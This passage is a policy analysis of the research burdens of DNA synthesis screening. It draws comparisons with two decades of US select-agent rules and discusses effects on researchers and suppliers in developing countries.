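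Virologists may also worry that their orders will look suspicious to the authorities. According to NTI, the 2026 policy has verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve. NIST has not yet standardized the procedures. If every flagged order produces a report, the virology group in the table would be reported about once a week. The records that suppliers must keep may also include descriptions of unpublished experiments.

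Some researchers will avoid the process. Gillum and Moritz report that confusing rules on risky research already lead some people to avoid sensitive subjects because they fear audits or damage to their reputation. Older pathogen rules may have encouraged the same response. Other researchers can get the DNA without ordering it, either from a repository such as Addgene or by asking a colleague for an existing plasmid, which is often cheaper and quicker than buying a new one. That spares the laboratory a supplier's questions, but informal sharing often leaves a poorer record of who has the material.

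### Benchtop synthesizers, new and old

Laboratories could once avoid both the wait and the questions by using a benchtop synthesizer. Chemical machines have existed since the 1980s, and newer enzymatic machines can make pieces of up to 120 base pairs, compared with about 50 previously, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

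New machines sold to federally funded laboratories will lose part of this advantage. Because a screener must authorize each job, a failed connection or an outage at the screener could stop work. According to NTI, the exception for offline use applies only under conditions that NIST has verified. A company that bought a machine to keep its designs secret would also need assurance about what the screener can see and store. NIST plans to test secure ways of transferring sequences for screening, which could ease this concern.

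HHS guidance from 2023 recommends that synthesizer owners restrict access to authorized staff, keep records of the sequences made, and protect the machine against tampering. A large core facility can assign these tasks to its manager, but a small laboratory has to give them to a scientist. Universities may also add approvals. Texas A&M's export controls office had to review every synthesizer purchase, and Wayne State University's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis* told researchers who made their own DNA to ask the safety office what the rules required.

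The exemption for machines already in laboratories spares owners the cost of replacement, but an old machine may still become unusable. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* notes that customers often depend on the manufacturer for proprietary reagents. If a manufacturer stopped selling reagents for an old model, owners would have to replace it even though no law required them to.

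If manufacturers offer trade-ins, the discount would mainly help laboratories that already wanted a newer machine. A start-up whose old machine still works would have to pay the rest of the price and retrain its staff, for little benefit. A cash buyback at the machine's full value to the owner would be fairer, but manufacturers have little reason to offer one unless the government pays.

Rules on resale could also burden laboratories. The Arms Control Association wants owners to report every sale or transfer of a synthesizer to a government agency. Export controls already cover machines that can make DNA longer than 1,500 base pairs, so a laboratory might need a license to send one to a partner abroad. A resale rule would add paperwork and probably lower the price of used machines, which would hurt sellers and help buyers who can pass the checks.

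Some evidence suggests that the used-equipment market needs better checks. From 2022 to 2025, HHS and the US Department of Agriculture sold 1,316 pieces of laboratory equipment, some to apparent resellers, according to CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*. Government investigators using fictitious identities acquired four items that experts considered a biosecurity risk. The article does not identify any of the equipment as a DNA synthesizer, so it shows weak checks on used equipment in general rather than a trade in dangerous synthesizers.

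### Would common standards reduce the burden?

Common standards would make follow-ups more predictable, but not necessarily less frequent. If some of the three suppliers that filled NIST's order without questions did so because they don't screen, a common standard would add follow-ups. If the standard exempted short diagnostic targets, suppliers could fill all twelve orders without questions. Gillum and Moritz favor the second approach, which they call functional risk tiering. Under it, suppliers would focus on whole genomes of dangerous pathogens and on combinations of genes that could make an organism more harmful, and would release harmless fragments.

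NIST's current tests do more to prevent missed threats than false alarms. Since August 2025, suppliers have been able to take a monthly test with 200 sequences they should flag, 200 they should not, and 600 that are ungraded. To pass, a supplier must catch more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and classify more than 75 percent correctly overall. If that overall score covers the 400 graded sequences, a supplier that caught every dangerous sequence could wrongly flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass.

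Actual results are much better than the pass mark requires. In July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75 percent of the dangerous sequences and had an overall accuracy of 97.88 percent, which implies that it wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of the harmless ones. But the pass mark gives buyers little protection if suppliers become more cautious once they face penalties. A separate limit on false alarms would help virologists most. NIST could set it at 5 percent, for example, without excluding a typical participant.

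Document standards would help start-ups more, because their difficulty is proving who they are. Suppliers could agree on which evidence is enough and what a company without publications can provide instead. Full openness would weaken security, however, and Sentinel Bio wants policies to preserve enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The two aims are mostly compatible, because a supplier can publish the list of documents it accepts without revealing how its software detects a disguised sequence.

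### Verifying customers in advance

Some commenters on the US screening guidance wanted the government to verify customers in advance or keep a list of approved ones, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. The officials who revised the guidance discussed the risks and burdens of such lists at length. If annual verification took three hours and each flagged order then needed only 15 minutes to explain the purpose, the virology group in the table would spend 15.5 hours a year instead of 75, almost 80 percent less.

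The choice of list determines who benefits. One proposal mentioned earlier would let screening companies use the government's list of institutions registered to hold select agents. That would help laboratories that work with the live pathogens, but a group that uses harmless Ebola plasmids may be at an institution that has never had to register. Gillum and Moritz propose certifying institutions for good training, incident reporting and screening, and giving the best ones lighter oversight. Large universities would find certification easiest, while a start-up would have to build the same procedures for far fewer orders. Suppliers might also come to suspect any uncertified customer.

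Approval also has to expire, because people change jobs, attackers can steal accounts, and trusted researchers can misuse their positions. Advance verification can confirm who someone is and where they work, but a supplier may still need to ask why a plant laboratory wants a gene from a human virus.

A credential that several suppliers accept would save more time and paperwork than approval by one supplier. A start-up that buys from four companies could prove its identity once instead of four times. NIST is exploring how its digital identity guidelines could support customer verification. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recommends expanding third-party screening, which could also help because a screener that works for several suppliers could reuse a check with the customer's permission.

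Suppliers will accept such a credential only if it protects them from penalties for a bad sale. Otherwise, they have good reason to repeat a check that someone else has already done. The government could provide this protection by ruling that a valid credential satisfies the supplier's duty to verify identity, while leaving the supplier responsible for reviewing the order itself.

Someone also has to pay for issuing the credential. If verification cost $200 a year, a university group that placed 100 orders a year would pay $2 per order, while a community laboratory that placed 20 would pay $10. A public subsidy would remove most of that difference at little cost. The community laboratory would still need a way to qualify without publications or a biosafety officer, such as by providing the evidence of legal registration and safety training that Carter and colleagues describe.

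## What two decades of select-agent rules cost laboratories

Scientists and institutions have had two decades to respond to the select-agent rules by changing subjects, hiring differently or giving up the work, so their experience shows more about research loss than a forecast can. But the rules are much more burdensome than DNA screening, and not all of that experience applies to people who buy DNA.

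The select-agent rules grew out of a 1995 sale of plague bacteria. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and white supremacist ties, ordered three vials from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that Harris used false letterhead to make a home address look like a laboratory. No law prohibited anyone from acquiring plague bacteria at the time. The supplier's staff became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about the wait and described experiments he planned. Police later found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment.

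Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories to register before they shipped or received a listed pathogen or toxin, but not if they only kept or used one. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with the bacterium and got one that was probably incomplete. New laws in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession and use.

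In late 2002, some safety experts predicted that the select-agent laws would affect 200 to 250 laboratories, but the committee drafting the new rule counted 1,653 that held listed agents, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*.

### What a registered laboratory has to do

An institution must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before holding a listed agent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Department of Agriculture run the program together. Each person who needs access submits identifying details such as fingerprints, and the FBI searches its records for anything that legally disqualifies them, such as a serious criminal charge, unlawful drug use or a dishonorable discharge from the military.

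A clearance originally lasted five years, but in 2012 the government shortened this to three. An institution with 30 cleared people went from renewing six clearances in an average year to renewing ten. At the same price per check, its annual cost for background checks rose by 67 percent.

The 2012 rule also created a stricter class, Tier 1, for the 15 agents and toxins that pose the greatest risk, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Tier 1 agents must be behind three physical barriers instead of the two required for other select agents, with an intrusion alarm and guards or police who can respond within 15 minutes. Institutions must assess whether each person with access to Tier 1 agents is suitable, watch for worrying behavior afterward, and monitor that person's health.

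*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, reports that these requirements followed the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher for 30 years, had sent the anthrax letters. Checks on buyers would not have stopped someone who already worked with the material.

A laboratory also has to label its stocks, keep inventory records for three years, and report any theft or loss. It needs the program's approval to transfer an agent, and the recipient must be registered too. Federal inspectors check compliance. Since 2017, laboratories that kill an agent to study it under lighter controls have had to prove with their own tests that the method works. The government added this requirement after Defense Department laboratories sent out anthrax samples that may have contained live spores.

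When an agency proposes such a rule, its impact analysis adds up the direct costs to everyone affected, such as the extra background checks. Berger (2018) argues that this total underestimates the consequences, because an institution can decide that even a small added expense or delay makes the work no longer worth doing, and the total leaves out the lost work.

### What happened to papers per million dollars

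Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for such losses in the scientific literature. They compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after 2002, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. They counted the papers published each year, their authors and how many of those authors were new, and they tracked which institutions worked together. They also divided the number of papers by the US research funding awarded.

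By most of these measures, select-agent research grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and larger networks of collaborating institutions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions.

But each paper cost far more. The cost per paper in the table is calculated from Morse's paper counts for the three organisms.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
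|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5-fold |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, gave the same anthrax figures in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Accounts differ on the control, *Klebsiella*. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reported that the figures for *Klebsiella* had not changed, and Discover repeated this, which would mean the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola is specific to select agents. If Morse is right, however, *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, so part of the increase reflects a general trend. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves anthrax papers 3.7 times as expensive as the trend would predict, and Ebola papers 1.5 times.

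Morse's figures are more specific and probably safer to use. But he worked for the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he was not a neutral observer.

Even the adjusted figures may overstate the effect of the rules, because the government began spending much more on this research at almost the same time. Biodefense funding at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases rose from $42 million in 2001 to $187 million in 2002, according to NIAID (2005). It later averaged about $1.6 billion a year, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

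A field that receives so much money so quickly will probably get fewer papers from each extra dollar. Suppose anthrax researchers had $10 million before 2002 and produced 170 papers, or 17 per million dollars. Their funding then rises to $100 million, and the extra $90 million yields 130 more papers. The average falls to 3 papers per million, as in the table, even though the original laboratories are as productive as before. New money might produce few papers because it goes to buildings, equipment or product development, or because newcomers need years to publish.

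Both explanations could account for the larger fall for anthrax than for Ebola. Ebola researchers already worked under the strictest containment, so new security rules probably changed less for them. But anthrax may also have attracted more of the new money because it was used in the 2001 attacks. The 2-to-5-fold increase that Dias and colleagues reported is probably best treated as an upper estimate of the rules' effect.

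The other negative finding was that authors entered and left select-agent research faster after 2002, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The rules may have driven some people out. Others may have entered the field for biodefense funding and left when a grant ended.

The results for international work are harder to interpret. Papers with both US and foreign authors increased for Ebola but declined for anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, the part of anthrax research one would expect the rules to affect least. Scientists may have become wary of foreign partners even where the law did not require it, or partnerships may have changed for unrelated reasons. US researchers dropped some foreign institutions and worked more closely with others.

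The National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) called this the most comprehensive study of the rules' effects on research. It also cited a comparison of two anthrax strains, in which scientists had published significantly more on the strain that was not a select agent. That is weak evidence against the rules, because they would probably publish more on a safer strain even if both were unregulated.

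### Support for the rules and fear of breaking them

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) describes a survey of lead researchers at federally funded biodefense centers. More than 90 percent believed that the government should regulate select agents, but a majority also worried about whether they were complying and had nobody to ask.

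This fear can lead institutions to do work that no rule requires. The 2017 requirement for tests of killed agents set no precise standard, and official guidance encouraged institutions to reduce the risk of surviving organisms as far as realistically possible. Some university biosafety committees responded by demanding extremely strict proof or withholding approval, according to Berger and colleagues. Nearly a year after the rule appeared, several virus laboratories still had no approved method. Their killed samples could not leave the high-containment rooms, so experiments that needed them had to wait.

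Inspectors added to the uncertainty by interpreting the same rule differently from year to year, so laboratories had to rewrite procedures that had already passed inspection. Several people told Berger and colleagues that they feared being fined for paperwork errors. Some researchers moved experiments to unregulated organisms for this reason.

The National Research Council committee concluded that counting vials was counterproductive because it created a false sense of security. A thief can take an undetectable trace of bacteria from a vial and grow a large quantity within about a day, leaving the number of vials unchanged. Counting makes more sense for nuclear material, which does not reproduce. The committee recommended recording which agents a laboratory has, where they are, and who has access to them.

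The committee also objected to applying the same security rules to more than 80 agents and toxins of very different risk. It wanted the government to rank them and concentrate on the most dangerous. The 2012 rule partly did this by creating Tier 1, which added requirements for the most dangerous agents but did not relax them for the rest. By 2016 the list was down to 65 entries, and the government was considering removing several more. The National Academies welcomed this but pointed out that some of the candidates for removal had been on the list for more than 15 years.

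After safety failures at government laboratories in 2014, the White House ordered a review of how the rules had affected science and security. The National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015) drew on comments from 118 people who had chosen to take part, so their complaints may not have been typical. The committee made 13 recommendations, including more consistent inspections, a better appeals process, and faster approvals in emergencies. It also proposed that people with clearance at one institution be allowed to start work at another without a new background check.

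As a compromise on inventories, the committee wanted laboratories to keep matching their records to physical samples but not to measure how much of a living agent each sample contained. It considered this good management but accepted that an inventory could not prove whether a theft had occurred. It left the question of who should pay for security to further analysis.

### Institutions, grants and taxpayers

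The law puts most duties on the registered institution, and universities generally paid for barriers and alarms from their own budgets. Upkeep cost about as much as buying and installing the equipment, and universities could get no federal grants for it. Institutions that already met strict Defense Department standards had few additional costs in 2012. Berger and colleagues based these findings on discussions with people at a limited number of institutions, so they show what kinds of cost arose but not how common each was.

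Public health and veterinary laboratories had a harder time. The average veterinary diagnostic laboratory was about 40 years old, so meeting the new standards could require major building work. A university could save money by restricting Tier 1 agents to a few rooms and people, but diagnostic laboratories often test for many diseases in shared spaces, so they would have had to put nearly all their staff through the suitability program. At the $2,000 or more per person that some institutions reported, a laboratory with 50 employees would pay at least $100,000, while a university that limited access to five people would pay at least $10,000.

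Research grants paid for the tests of killed agents because the tests were experiments, whereas institutions usually cover security from overhead. The cost ranged from about $100,000 for two lower-risk agents to several million dollars for a laboratory with several agents and methods. A group with $1 million in grants that spent $100,000 on testing would have had a tenth less for the research it had promised, and the funding agency would have received less research for its money.

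Taxpayers paid for much of the security in vaccine and drug development. Small and mid-sized companies usually hire contract laboratories to do their select-agent experiments. These laboratories pay for guards, alarms and clearances and recover the cost through higher fees. The companies pass the fees on to the government, which funds most development of treatments for select agents. According to Berger and colleagues, industry therefore bore very little of the cost. But unless Congress increased the biodefense budget, any extra spending on security reduced the money for research by the same amount.

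The government's D in the earlier formula was close to zero because it had decided to buy these products and there was no unregulated way to develop them. Universities could not pass on their costs so easily, because a grant pays for a fixed amount of overhead and they had no customers who would pay more for anthrax research.

### Students and junior researchers

Much of the remaining cost was time. One select-agent researcher estimated that administration took up 20 to 25 percent of working hours, or 400 to 500 hours in a 2,000-hour year. Senior researchers with large groups can share this work, but junior faculty have to do much of it themselves while they are setting up a laboratory and before it has produced papers. Their universities do not postpone tenure decisions because a federal approval was late.

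Graduate degrees involving select agents took one to two years longer than average, according to Berger and colleagues. If a student would otherwise have moved to a job that paid $25,000 a year more, the delay cost that student $25,000 to $50,000, a loss that would not appear in any compliance budget. The rules may account for only part of the delay, because work with dangerous pathogens is slow even without them.

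New employees also had to wait for clearance. The background check took one to a few months for US citizens and could take much longer for foreign nationals. Until then, someone with clearance had to escort them wherever they could reach a select agent. They could learn procedures in another laboratory but could contribute little to the research. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreign scientists because they could not afford to pay them through the wait.

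Visiting scientists lost opportunities too. Most host institutions did not want to be liable for a mistake, so they made visitors join their clearance program even if the visitors already belonged to one at home. Several institutions cut or ended their visitor programs. Students who might have learned a technique on a short visit had to learn it another way, and researchers who needed a visitor's skills had to manage without them.

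### Research and collections that laboratories gave up

Twenty-seven institutions withdrew from the program in 2015. Another 16 withdrew in 2016, about 5 percent of the 291 registered at the end of 2015, and 276 were registered at the end of 2016. According to the program's annual reports, institutions withdrew because they had changed research focus, transferred the work to another institution, or wanted to reduce paperwork. Little science may have been lost where another institution took over, but the totals do not separate these cases from laboratories that stopped the work.

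People at institutions that had ended their select-agent programs told Berger and colleagues that they would probably not restart one for a new employee. Several universities had hired few or no select-agent researchers in recent years but kept recruiting tuberculosis researchers, whose work also requires high containment but does not involve a select agent. This suggests that the select-agent rules, rather than the general expense of containment, discouraged hiring. Limited funding may also have discouraged it. The National Academies noted that federal biodefense funding had been flat, so it fell after inflation, and that money for the regional research centers ended in 2014.

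The addition of the SARS coronavirus to the list in 2012 is a clearer example, because researchers already studying the virus suddenly had to meet the full requirements. Many closed their SARS programs and moved to unregulated pathogens. One, who knew the requirements from working with another select agent, switched mainly to avoid the administrative work. Eight years later, a related coronavirus caused a pandemic. Nobody can say what the abandoned projects would have contributed, but losing them could matter to the public even if the loss looks small in a laboratory's accounts.

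Some veterinary laboratories stopped testing for select agents even though the law exempted them from registration. The exemption removed most of the legal burden, but they still had to document any select agent within seven days of finding it, and they worried about penalties for mistakes, especially during an outbreak. When these laboratories stopped, farmers lost a local source of testing, and an outbreak might take longer to detect.

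Other laboratories destroyed their collections of microbes because they were worried about compliance. The National Academies reported that many irreplaceable samples were lost this way. Hospital laboratories also routinely destroyed new patient samples when they lacked the resources to transfer them legally. Because microbes evolve, a researcher who has only old samples may test a drug or vaccine against strains that no longer resemble those in circulation. Destroying a sample saved the laboratory money but deprived researchers who might have needed it years later.

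### How far the comparison with DNA screening holds

Select-agent rules place heavy duties on few institutions. Engells (2005), in *Biosecurity of Select Agents and Toxins*, counted more than 230 universities that routinely used select agents, or about one in 50 of the more than 11,000 universities and private organizations in US biomedical research. DNA screening affects nearly all laboratories that work with genes, but it usually takes them a few minutes or no time at all.

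The two controls also cover different material. The select-agent rules apply to synthetic DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious select-agent virus, and to sequences that encode the toxic form of a listed toxin. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that, for viruses, the rules cover only whole genomes and not shorter sequences of concern. Someone who buys a harmless fragment of Ebola DNA may have to answer a supplier's questions, but doesn't need FBI clearance, an alarm or an inspection to keep it.

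The increase in the cost per paper therefore cannot be applied to DNA buyers. Even after adjustment for the control, Ebola papers cost about 50 percent more. RAND estimates that a screening mandate would raise research costs by at most 0.2 percent, 1/250 of that increase. If that estimate were far too low, screening would still be much cheaper for a typical laboratory. The gap in time spent is smaller for the laboratories most affected by screening. The virology group in the earlier example spent 75 hours a year on flagged orders, about a sixth of the time the select-agent researcher spent on administration.

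DNA suppliers resemble the institutions registered in the select-agent program more closely than DNA customers do. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, compared with 276 registered institutions, and suppliers that seek federal certification will face similar lasting duties. The select-agent experience suggests that upkeep will cost these suppliers about as much as setup, and that those with the least relevant business will drop out first.

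A small company that sees ten sequences of concern a year might stop selling them but stay in the market, just as veterinary laboratories stopped testing for select agents. It would no longer need an experienced reviewer, and its ordinary customers would notice no change. A virologist might then have only a few large suppliers to choose from. Counts of rejected orders would not include this loss if the company's website told customers not to place such orders.

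Losses from screening would probably also be concentrated in a few fields. RAND expects a mandate to reduce DNA orders by 0.6 percent overall. If suppliers flag 1.5 percent of orders and the whole reduction comes from that group, 40 percent of flagged orders would disappear. That is an extreme case, because some of RAND's reduction comes from higher prices and other general effects. But the researchers who stopped studying SARS were also a tiny share of biologists, and their departure would hardly have changed an average across all of biology.

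An anthrax specialist can avoid select-agent rules by switching to an unregulated bacterium, while still using much of the same equipment. A molecular biologist can hardly stop using DNA but can avoid sequences that cause screening delays. Screening is therefore unlikely to drive many people out of biology, but it could change which questions they study.

The comparison with DNA screening is also limited because the select-agent rules came with new research money. The numbers of select-agent papers and authors rose after 2002, while the government was spending billions of dollars on biodefense. DNA screening comes with no similar increase in funding, so that growth offers little reassurance to a university that has to pay for compliance from its existing budget.

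The security benefits may differ in the opposite direction. *Everywhere You Look* (Rambhia, Ribner and Gronvall, 2011) mapped the countries where select agents had recently caused disease and showed that almost all of them also occur in nature. A skilled attacker might therefore find one without using a registered laboratory. Smallpox no longer circulates, and a newly designed virus would not be found in nature either, so control of DNA orders may block a route that has fewer substitutes. But a purchased gene can be copied in bacteria and shared with a colleague, and checks at the point of sale will not detect those copies any better than counting vials would.

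Plans to let DNA customers verify themselves once and use the result with every supplier could run into a problem already seen with clearances. FBI clearance is about as authoritative as a credential can be, yet host institutions still put cleared visitors through their own programs. DNA suppliers would probably repeat each other's checks too, unless accepting a valid credential protected them from penalties.

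The sequence list needs an easy way to remove entries as well as add them. Regulators have a clear reason to add a sequence after a new discovery or scare, but few laboratories would benefit from a removal, and those may already have moved to other research. NIST could set a review date for each entry and remove it then unless someone can show that the risk still justifies listing it. It could also phase in additions, so that researchers who already use a sequence have time to arrange their paperwork before suppliers start holding their orders.

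Agencies could measure the effects of DNA screening from the start. The National Research Council recommended regular evaluation of the select-agent rules in 2009, but Berger and colleagues later found little or no quantitative data on the rules' indirect effects. Before the new DNA policy takes full effect, NIST could ask suppliers how many sequences of concern they sell, how long they hold flagged orders, and how many they refuse, broken down by universities, start-ups and community laboratories. Surveys could ask researchers which projects they had considered and dropped. If virologists then began to order less, the agencies would have a baseline for comparison. Dias and colleagues had to reconstruct theirs from old papers.

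## Access for researchers and suppliers in developing countries

US and European screening rules also affect laboratories and suppliers in countries that have no such rules. A researcher in Kampala or Dhaka may have trouble proving to a distant supplier that an order is legitimate. A local supplier may have to pay for screening to keep its American and European customers.

Many researchers have yet to face this burden. In interviews conducted across 15 African countries by IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit, researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*).

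Researchers in these countries could also gain from a materials-first policy, because dropping model safeguards would remove barriers such as the early restriction of Mythos 5.1 to US organizations. But a Kenyan biologist would still need DNA to test anything the model designed.

### The evidence a distant supplier expects

Suppliers often start screening a customer by checking the email address, because a university domain is quick to check. Yet suppliers told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses, even when they work at well-established universities. Of the 41 researchers whom Acelas and colleagues profiled, eight had no institutional address. Four of those eight worked at institutions on a US government screening list, so each would trigger two warnings. The profiles were not a random sample, so they don't show how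 common the problem is.

Acelas and colleagues warn that customers with little online presence will wait longer or face closer scrutiny, and that this could disproportionately affect researchers in low- and middle-income countries. Using AI to check customers would not solve the problem, since it searches the same public record and made the fewest errors with European customers.

Institutional approval can be just as hard to show. An early IBBIS form required a sign-off from every established life sciences institution. Reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories, including ones funded by the Institut Pasteur and the vaccine funder CEPI, have no formal approval process. The form could have delayed vaccine researchers because nobody at their institution was responsible for signing it. IBBIS now accepts other evidence.

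Some researchers have good evidence of their legitimacy that foreign suppliers don't recognize. In certain countries, everyone who works with recombinant DNA can show a government license, which is stronger evidence than an email domain. But suppliers often don't know the licensing rules in each country they serve. Carter and colleagues want a reference list of the approvals to expect in each country, and a baseline that sets what suppliers must verify but lets the proof vary by country. These measures would probably help researchers in poorer countries more than faster software would.

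Sanctions are harder to deal with because the obstacle is legal. Sanctions lists differ between countries, so one supplier may legally serve a university that another has to turn away. Most countries have no list of their own, so their suppliers have to choose whose list to follow.

Many researchers buy from a national reseller, such as FastBio in Brazil or Premas Life Sciences in India, and never deal with the manufacturer. The reseller passes the order to a foreign partner and handles delivery. The suppliers' consortium tells its members to sell only to resellers that agree to identify the final user. A reseller that knows the local universities could make these checks easier. But if the manufacturer stops trusting a reseller, all of that reseller's customers lose their source at the same time.

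No published study breaks down refusals by customers' country. RAND's overall figure of fewer than one rejection in 100,000 orders could hide a serious problem for customers in low-income countries. If one order in 1,000 came from these countries and suppliers refused one in 200 of those, the refusals would make up only one in 200,000 of all orders, but those customers would be refused at 500 times RAND's upper limit. The count would also leave out researchers who never managed to open an account.

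Sentinel Bio also wants 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, but it sets no numerical target for its goal of easy access for legitimate customers. Without a target, ideally one for each region, a funder could declare success while laboratories in some countries waited months.

### A hold on top of shipping and customs

EBRC's figure of about a week for a gene applies to well-served places. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for Africa or South Asia. BioSpectrum India's interview *The biggest challenges in sourcing synthetic DNA are turnaround time, customisation, logistics* also names supply reliability as a problem. Its title does not mention screening, which is consistent with the African interviews.

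Suppose a laboratory in a developing country waits four weeks for a gene, one for production and three for shipping and customs, while a laboratory in Boston waits one week in total. A one-week hold delays both by the same seven days, though it lengthens the first laboratory's wait by a quarter and doubles the second's. The first laboratory is worse off mainly if few other suppliers deliver there, or if its import paperwork lists the supplier that is holding the order. Because of time zones, three short questions can also take three days to answer.

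Price increases would hurt poorer laboratories more. RAND's estimate that research costs would rise by at most 0.2 percent assumes that DNA takes up little of the budget. DNA's share is likely to be higher where salaries are low and DNA is imported. If invoices rose by 16 percent, a laboratory that spends €5,000 a year on genes would pay €800 more. That is 0.16 percent of a €500,000 budget but 1.6 percent of a €50,000 one.

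Export controls already treat foreign customers differently from domestic ones. A US virologist who buys from a US supplier needs no export license, but a colleague in Nairobi who orders the same sequence may have to wait while the supplier obtains one. Forty-two countries and the EU follow the Australia Group's export-control lists, which cover sequences that "endow or enhance pathogenicity". Carter and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't define which sequences qualify. A cautious supplier may therefore apply for a license it doesn't need, or decline the sale. France avoided some of this uncertainty in 2023 by specifying sequence lengths and naming genes.

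### Why suppliers outside the main markets fall behind

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, just under 10 percent, have publicly identifiable screening. The data come from IBBIS's global map, which is also the source of RAND's count of 1,000 companies, so the total evidently depends on when and how suppliers are counted. IBBIS includes resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and has found suppliers in 81 countries.

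The 10 percent may leave out companies that screen without announcing it. The largest suppliers do screen, and they handle a large share of the world's orders. The other 630 or so companies are not all in poor countries. IBBIS also estimates that more than 500 companies would need to screen to be sure of complying with local policy, which includes export controls and pathogen licenses. A supplier can therefore break the law by shipping the wrong sequence even where no law mentions screening.

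Zakaria and colleagues argue that technical, economic and legal gaps make each other worse. They describe a supplier in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia that decides to screen orders voluntarily. It can download capable software, but its government has published no guidance and has no channel for reporting suspicious orders. No funder or customer rewards screening, and competitors that skip it can deliver sooner and charge less, so the supplier has good reason to delay.

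Screening standards are rising as suppliers in the United States and Europe gain experience. Early US guidance covered only sequences unique to regulated pathogens, but practice is moving toward judging sequences by what they do, including AI-designed variants that barely resemble a known threat. A company that starts screening in 2028 will therefore have more to learn than one that started in 2018. Overlapping definitions of a sequence of concern also make it harder for a company without biosecurity staff to know where to begin.

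This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Across more than 60 countries, those without a screening policy also tend to lack suppliers that screen. This could be because weak policy discourages screening, or because screening policies and suppliers that screen are both rare where the DNA market is small. The paper is a perspective based on existing documents and map data, and its coauthors include people from IBBIS and SecureDNA, which both offer free screening tools.

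Labor costs should favor suppliers in developing countries. The manual check that Acelas and colleagues timed would cost $1.56 at $6 an hour, compared with $14.04 at $54 an hour. But finding someone who can judge a virus sequence may be harder than paying them, and the fixed costs of procedures, testing and legal advice would not fall as far.

### Paying for another country's rules

US customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Because foreign suppliers must follow US rules to serve those customers, the paper estimates that US requirements could reach roughly half of global orders, and it presents this as an advantage over diplomacy. However, foreign suppliers pay to comply with rules that their own governments had no vote on.

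A hypothetical Indian supplier fills 10,000 orders a year at $100 each, 5 percent of them for US customers. If certification costs $50,000 a year, the fixed compliance cost assumed earlier for a small supplier, it would take all the company's revenue from US orders. The company would probably stop selling to US customers. If it kept selling to them, perhaps hoping to grow in the US, it could spread the cost over all its orders at $5 each, and Indian laboratories would then pay most of the cost of complying with a US rule.

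The US policy may also affect foreign researchers directly. An African university partnering on a US grant seems to be bound by it and, if so, would have to import DNA from a certified company even if an uncertified supplier nearby could deliver sooner.

The EU's proposed mandate would cover every business that sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. A foreign supplier with €10 million in annual revenue, including €200,000 from the EU, could face a fine of €500,000, two and a half times its EU sales. Many small exporters would reasonably decide that selling there wasn't worth the risk.

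Some of the money spent abroad would go to the United States, because nearly all the companies that sell screening services are there. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recommends tax incentives and export credits to help them expand. A foreign supplier that hired a US company might also have to persuade its customers to let that company check their unpublished designs.

Large foreign suppliers can manage all this. The Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke already belong to the consortium and attest to screening, although China has no national screening policy. For smaller suppliers, mutual recognition of certification would help most. ISO 20688-2, a standard published in 2024, came out of global negotiations, and the same paper recommends that US policy align with it. If the US and the EU both accepted one audit against that standard, a supplier could pay for certification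 once instead of twice.

### Peaceful exchange or protection from pandemics

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 bans biological weapons, but under Article X its member states also undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes and to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, have long complained that the Australia Group's export controls break this commitment by letting a club of mainly rich states decide who may buy what. The same complaint could be made about screening rules written in Washington and enforced through market access.

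*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, by Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, argues the opposite from the same treaty. The treaty's ban covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it includes those made from synthetic DNA. Article III forbids states to transfer such agents to anyone for use as weapons, and Article IV requires them to take the measures needed to prevent this. The paper concludes that states must adopt controls, and that screening meets this obligation without hampering peaceful uses.

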